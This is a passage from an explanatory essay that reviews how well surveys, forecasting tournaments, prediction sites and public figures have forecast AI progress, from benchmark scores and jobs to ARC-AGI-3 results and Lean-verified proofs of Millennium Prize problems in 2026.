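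These dates come from a combined forecast, not from the middle respondent's answer. Each researcher gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. Analysts fit a curve through each researcher's points, combine the curves into one, and report the year in which it crosses 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining require judgment calls. Suppose five researchers give HLMI a 90, 80, 30, 20 and 10 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Their average is 46 percent, so an analyst who uses averages will report a date soon after 2040. Their median is only 30 percent, so an analyst who uses medians may report a much later one. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called the 2059 figure "a complicated aggregate forecast" in *What do ML researchers think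 about AI in 2022?* (2022) and said that leaving out the answers about full automation biased it.

### How much the wording matters

In every round, the forecast date is more than half a century later when the question asks about occupations (full automation of labor) rather than tasks (HLMI). Thinking first about jobs such as surgery may contribute to the gap, and so may a difference in the instructions. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that only the HLMI question tells researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who fears a war or a ban on AI might therefore give a later date for full automation. That could explain some of the gap, but researchers would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain all of it.

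Researchers also give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some of them for the year by which high-level machine intelligence has a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it arrives by a given year. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but in the 2016 survey, those asked for a probability gave consistently later forecasts.

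Using an easier definition of HLMI, on the other hand, seems to have had little effect on forecasts, even though an easier milestone should come earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* used a median-worker definition, but researchers who answered in late 2019 put the 50 percent date at 2060, almost the same as the dates the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 found for a stricter definition. Respondents seem to have reported a general feeling about how far off advanced AI is, with little attention to the definition they were given.

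It is also unclear whom the surveys represent. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round and received 2,052 replies, from which it removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 the response rate was 15 percent. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had often not opened the invitation. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the published dates are too early. The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies probably makes the dates too late, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

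### What the earlier dates show

In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier in eight years. If experts always thought it was twenty years away, the date would have moved eight years later. The largest move, from 2059 to 2047, came in the fourteen months when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The number of conferences in the sample also rose from two to six between those rounds, so the respondents were not fully comparable, but the date moved another five years earlier in the next round, which again used six. Researchers were evidently responding to what AI could do, which counts against the most cynical reading of Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. However, the latest answer, 18 years, falls within that cluster.

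The revisions are better evidence that the old dates were wrong than that the new ones are right. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so several revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress. But three revisions are not many, and extrapolating from them would be a mistake. If HLMI's date kept moving at the pace of 2023 to 2024, it would reach the present within a few years whether or not anyone was close to building HLMI. The full-automation date also shows that forecasts can reverse direction, because it moved almost 30 years *later* between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier.

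### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve on occasional surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Asking the same panel repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people are answering.

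The panel's forecasts of AGI need careful reading. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so without that condition the experts give AGI roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and their date for even odds is later still. (The sum is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions.)

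Another complication is that the experts were predicting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Asking about future opinion avoids having to define AGI in advance, but the answers are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all see no chance of a majority choosing it.

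Anyone can register a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, so forecasters there can respond to news much faster than a survey that takes almost two years to publish. In 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours observed that the site's forecast for AGI had fallen over four years from about 50 years away to about five. The fall then stopped, and in late July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

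The Metaculus date is about 18 years earlier than the institute's experts predict, partly because the Metaculus target is easier. To count as the first general AI system, a machine has to pass a short list of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. A machine could pass them all and still be a worse lawyer, accountant or physicist than the 90th-percentile professional it must beat under the institute's definition.

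## Have recent forecasts of AI progress been too fast or too slow?

Nobody can say yet which forecasts of AGI were right, but people have made hundreds of smaller forecasts about AI since 2016, and many can now be checked. Among the forecasts that missed by the most, those about what AI could do on tests were mostly too slow, while those about when AI would take over a job were mostly too fast. Both patterns have exceptions, and the biggest is the revenue of AI companies, which grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

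### Researchers' dates for specific tasks

The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared their median predictions with events up to 2023. He counted six tasks that AI had done earlier than the researchers expected and six on which it was late, and concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias. The early tasks mostly involved language and programming, and the late ones mostly involved games, plus folding laundry.

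The survey's 2022 round asked about the same tasks. The table shows some of the answers, with two outcomes from after Alexander's grading.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
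| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university math contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

With the last two rows, the split is no longer even. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. In 2026, Williams reports, AI systems produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The dates forecast in 2016 for these two tasks were therefore about 26 and 40 years too late. The date forecast for Angry Birds is so far at most six years too early.

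The 2022 answers look much worse. By 2023 AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than the researchers expected, and none later. This count proves little, because every date they gave was 2024 or later, so a check in 2023 could only find forecasts that were too slow. The size of the errors is better evidence. AI did eight of the nine tasks before the year by which the researchers gave it even a 10 percent chance of doing so. It had already done three of them when the survey went out, including the poker task. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and did five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Since one system did all five, they are close to a single surprise.

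Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, a habit that might also explain why so many forecasts put human-level AI twenty years away. Over the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half the shift that this habit alone would produce.

### Tournaments and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, so forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, arranged a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, to rise from about 7 percent to about 13 percent by June 2022. It rose to 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57 percent, and the best model scored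 68 percent.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. A year later he made new probabilistic forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. These forecasts were good, which suggests that people can correct this kind of error once they have seen it.

In the 2022 tournament where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. The experts' forecast was nearly four times as high, but its Brier penalty was 0.84, not much better than the superforecasters' 0.95. Two well-known figures in AI safety, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also disagreed publicly about this question in 2022. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent, so both thought gold was unlikely, but AI achieved it by 2025.

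Forecasters did not always err in this direction. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts on those 69 questions for bias. The true answer fell above the forecast's median about as often as below it, as one would expect from unbiased forecasts.

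The errors only appeared when he separated the questions by subject:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but the difference could easily be chance.

Some of these indicators had little to do with AI. For example, one set of computing questions was about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions were resolved before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. About 70 percent of the forecasts beat a guess with probability spread evenly over the allowed range, but the average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard.

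### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far more bullish than most researchers.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
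|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems, where 1 is an expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
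| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, expected too little progress on two and expected too much on one. Some of them had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so people who answered after the announcement were forecasting a much smaller jump.

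The forecasters were less accurate about risk. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models on cybersecurity, 65 percent on autonomy, and 30 percent on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

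The worst miss was revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The forecast was too low partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, which would still have been far too low.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected it later, so a good one-year forecast of benchmark scores is weak evidence that a person's HLMI date is right. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that they are a poor guide to HLMI.

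Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who built an influential model of AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, came third. She overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and underestimated revenue. In January 2026 she made new forecasts, including one for the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then just under five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a 60 percent chance that the result would fall between about 15 and 40 hours.

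Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that by March she thought this was "much too conservative". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model was solving many of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR researcher who said that "extremely noisy" should be taken literally. But Cotra also found that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. She raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

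On November 20, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. If a work week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, and the result is near the top of her range. But her March revision may turn out too high, because at that doubling rate 40 hours in late November would grow to only a little over 50 hours by the end of December. The tasks have also changed since January, so neither comparison is exact.

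### Claims that AI was about to stall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that larger neural networks would remain unreliable unless researchers combined them with methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He gave no deadline, so the essay can't be scored strictly, but deep learning kept advancing. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the gold-medal score at the Olympiad came two years after that.

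Marcus was right that larger models would keep stating falsehoods with confidence. His checkable predictions also did well. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several more GPT-4-level models, no giant leap beyond GPT-4 and no robust solution to false statements. This described most of 2024 fairly well, although OpenAI's first reasoning models, released from September, were a bigger advance than he had predicted.

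Other skeptics made more specific predictions and were wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT got no better than a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm two months later.

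These skeptics mistook a fault in current models for a limit of the method, as Dreyfus did with the programs of the 1960s. Deep learning may still have limits, but their failed predictions show that what AI cannot do yet is a poor guide to what it will be unable to do in two years.

### Radiologists, robotaxis and programmers

The best-known forecasts that were too fast are about work. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, made one at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. The others came from heads of companies.

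| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "Within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Missed for the job as a whole |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019 | "I feel very confident in predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Missed; a small supervised service began in 2025 |
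| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry |

Hinton also said that "people should stop training radiologists now". If hospitals had followed this advice, they would have too few radiologists. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology. AI matches specialists at finding certain conditions in certain kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine unusual cases, talk to patients and other doctors, and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and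 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had said in 2016 that his prediction might take ten years to come true, but that period ended in November 2026.

Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong mainly about Tesla. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, within the deadline Musk had set for Tesla. But the service took years to reach other cities, and most people still drive themselves.

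Amodei's forecast came closer to the truth than the table suggests. In October 2025 he claimed that AI was already writing 90 percent of the code in many teams at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Even if that was accurate, it doesn't mean AI was doing 90 percent of the programmers' work, since people still decide what to build and check whether it works.

Anthropic has made a much bolder forecast that can soon be checked. It expects "powerful AI", meaning roughly systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, by early 2027. The safety research group Redwood Research tried to state the forecast precisely enough to test, and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

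### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Williams cites it as a forecast that has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2022 companies would fine-tune large models into fun but erratic chatbots, which intellectuals would dismiss as shallow. In 2023, the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the hype would be enormous. By 2026, people would have capable AI assistants.

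Some of his predictions were wrong. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero had placed in the top 10 percent of players in an online league by 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened to nearly that extent. The larger mistake was again about effects on society, although one scenario is too little evidence for a general rule.

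He stopped at 2026 because, as he put it later, he "chickened out" of writing about what came next. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, with Alexander among the co-writers, published that continuation as *AI 2027*. Its main steps are:

1. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable.
2. In early 2026, the leading company's research on algorithms goes 50 percent faster because of AI.
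3. In March 2027, AI becomes better at coding than the best human engineers.
4. By the autumn of 2027, AI surpasses the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

The scenario describes a course of events its writers found plausible, not a median forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI at the time was 2028, so a one-year delay would not make his own forecast wrong.

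The first results were behind the scenario's schedule when a discussion in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, compared the two in the summer of 2025. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from about 64 to 85 percent by the end of August, but it had reached only about 75, roughly half the expected gain. One participant noted that the scenario's curve put the 80 percent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, and he could not see how another model that year would do eight times better. No model did that year, but METR's chart reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early.

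Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the scenario's 2025 predictions themselves and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By then they had already moved their dates later, but they soon moved them earlier again. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It shortened its forecasts again in November.

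METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places this several months ahead of the scenario. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate has wide error bars, and its critics dispute what caused the speed-up.

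The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He writes that AI should by now complete tasks that take a person months, according to the curve in *AI 2027*. He compares this with internal data from AI companies, in which models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments for faulty requests and tools. By this comparison, *AI 2027* was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100.

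The comparison is too harsh. The forecast was for METR's kind of software task, timed by a skilled person new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in that code might finish as much as ten times faster. The scenario also warned that real work could be much harder than the tests. But METR's figure of about a work week is still far short of months. Going from one week to two months takes about three doublings, or nearly a year at the latest rate. The scenario's curve gets steeper over time, so a delay of a few months at the start of 2026 has grown much longer by the end of the year.

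### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few forecasters on either side of the debate have been as open about their record as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions, with dates attached, about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has graded them every New Year's Day since and intends to continue until 2050.

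He wrote the list to counter hype, and his predictions about robotics and cars were generally much closer than Musk's. But many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event comes early, so "no earlier than 2030" would still be right if the event happened in 2070. His record is therefore good evidence that many promised technologies did not arrive quickly, but poor evidence that he knew when they would.

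At least one of his dates looks too late. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened a service very close to this to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Remote staff still advise the cars when they get stuck, so a strict grader could decide the cars aren't driverless.

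His predictions about AI itself are harder to judge. He expected the field to agree between 2023 and 2027 on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and said that someone had probably already published papers on it. Large language models fit the dates, and the design behind them had appeared in a 2017 paper, but they are a form of deep learning. He also correctly predicted that by 2020 the press would run stories announcing the end of the deep learning era, though the stories were wrong.

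### Slow on tests, fast on effects?

A popular summary of this record is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical effects. Epoch AI cites a version by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. Sorting the forecasts above by subject gives a less tidy result:

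| Subject | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and contests | MATH, MMLU, Olympiad gold, Putnam, Cybench, OSWorld | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified (twice) |
| Use and economic effect | AI revenue, Brooks on taxis | Technology stocks | Radiologists, Tesla robotaxis, AI-written code, public concern |

The rule about tests describes 2021 and 2022 well. By 2025 some forecasts were too fast and others too slow, at least among people who followed AI closely. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, as Steinhardt did, or the AI Digest survey may have attracted optimists.

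The rule about effects holds for whole jobs because the tasks used to test models differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways METR's original tasks differ: a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other people or AI agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. A model can get very good at such tasks and still do a whole job badly. METR's newer tests include work that requires more judgment, and the models did worse on it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People who go straight from a test score to a date for replacing workers, as Hinton did for radiologists, will tend to pick a date that is too early.

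It is too broad to say that forecasters overestimate AI's practical effects, because they made that error about replacing people but not about spending. The 421 forecasters were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, which is roughly what GPT-4 had cost by 2023. Customers and investors evidently found AI worth paying for long before it could replace a whole profession. This is possible because $30 billion a year is well under 1 percent of what Americans earn in wages.

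The slow and fast forecasts also come from different kinds of sources. Most of the slow ones come from tournaments and surveys, whose organizers recorded every answer, while most of the fast ones come from public statements by famous men, several of whom were selling the product. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect the forecasters' motives rather than the subject of the forecasts. Only in the Metaculus tournament and the AI Digest survey did the same people answer both kinds of question. The Metaculus results support the rule weakly, because the economic result could be chance. The AI Digest results contradict the rule on revenue but support it on public concern.

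### How selective the examples are

People remember spectacularly wrong forecasts about AI, such as Musk's, more than cautious ones that proved right, so famous examples can't show how often forecasters err in each direction. The Metaculus tournament comes closest to a fair sample because its organizers fixed the questions in advance, and its results showed no overall bias. But 42 of its 111 questions were still open when Prieto graded it, and the forecasters were volunteers on one website.

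Timing also distorts the record, because a forecast with a distant date can be proved wrong today only if it was too slow. The 2066 date for theorems failed as soon as AI reached that milestone, decades early, but nobody will know until 2066 if a forecast for that year is too optimistic.

For AGI, the distortion runs in the opposite direction, as it did among the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, because only the early dates have had a chance to fail. Musk's forecast of 2025 has already failed, while a forecast of 2100 can't be shown to be too late until AGI appears.

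## What limits might keep superintelligence from arriving soon?

Forecasts on both sides have been poor, but there may still be real barriers between today's AI and superintelligence. Skeptics give four main reasons to think so. Present systems may lack an essential ability. High test scores may be weak evidence of general competence. The computing power, electricity, chips, data and money behind recent progress may run short. And institutions may take decades to make use of what AI can do. Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive argument for this kind of skepticism. The results of 2026 have weakened the claim about missing abilities the most. The claim about institutions has held up best, but it is mainly about AI's effects.

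### A missing ability

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets a person or animal predict what an action will do before taking it. He wants systems that learn mostly from video rather than by predicting text, predict abstract features of what will happen next, and plan by predicting the results of possible actions. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

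He has also argued that errors in generated text must accumulate. If each word has a chance *e* of making an answer wrong, and errors are never corrected, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 words and less than 0.01 percent for 10,000.

Gary Marcus blames the unreliability he described in 2022 on the way neural networks learn. He thinks they pick up statistical patterns without stable rules, so they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. He wants to add symbolic methods to supply those rules.

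Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving, is much more favorable to language models. Still, in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away, partly because models don't learn continually. A model's internal numbers are set during training and stay fixed while people use it, so it loses whatever it worked out in one session unless someone supplies notes in the next. An employee who forgot each day's work overnight would never get much better at the job. Karpathy also concluded from his work at Tesla that every extra "nine" of reliability, from 90 percent to 99 to 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before.

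If these critics are right, AI should do badly in unfamiliar settings, very long chains of reasoning, and work that depends on memory. Events in 2026 tested the first two predictions directly and the third partly.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

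ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, and an AI that needs fewer actions than that player gets no bonus. If the player took 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets 1 percent for the level.

The scores depend on which of two set-ups produced them. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, used for like-for-like comparison, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories.

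| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37%, as first published | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Progress was slow at first. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, both released after the launch. The July scores are from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

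Squaring the efficiency ratio makes both the early failure and the later rise look more dramatic than they were. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human on every level scores 1 percent, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63 percent. An eightfold gain in efficiency therefore multiplies the score by 63. But there was still a real gain, as Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

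ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. This is a simple, symbolic world model, and Astra produced it without the new architecture LeCun recommends. However, the games are small worlds with tidy rules, and a kitchen or a building site is much harder to describe this way.

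The right-hand column bears on Karpathy's objection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly five times as high when its reasoning carried over between actions, so much of what had looked like weak reasoning was forgetting. Engineers fixed the forgetting without retraining the model. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them. But they preserve memory only within a single game. Karpathy was talking about a worker who improves over months, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

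### Who has checked the 2026 proofs?

Mathematics is a harder test of long reasoning because one wrong step can ruin a proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these Millennium Prize Problems.

Both proofs rely on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel applies fixed rules and makes no statistical guesses, unlike an AI checking another AI's work.

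The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In its example, a vortex shrinks and speeds up until the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time, though the fluid's total energy stays finite. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, this settles the Clay Institute's versions C and D of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that checking the proof in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though it still had to survive further scrutiny.

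Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and found that the two differ. For instance, one lemma in the written proof bounds a solution using four extra derivatives of the input, whereas the closest result in the code needs five and reaches its bound by another route. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, but this does not show that the written argument is correct. That argument still needs ordinary peer review, and they take no position on its correctness. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was technically sound but had learned very little from it.

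The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much code, so confidence depends on ruling out the ways a computer check can go wrong:

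- **The code might prove a different statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement for Mathlib the year before, so nobody had tailored it to Alpöge's proof.
- **It might contain a hidden assumption.** unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.
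- **Lean might have a bug.** Checkers written separately from Lean's own kernel, some in other programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified the statement and the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that all 175,187 modules had compiled. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), says that a few slower repeat checks were still running on November 22, but the completed ones had found no errors. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

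The theorem is therefore very probably true, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, thinks no human fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

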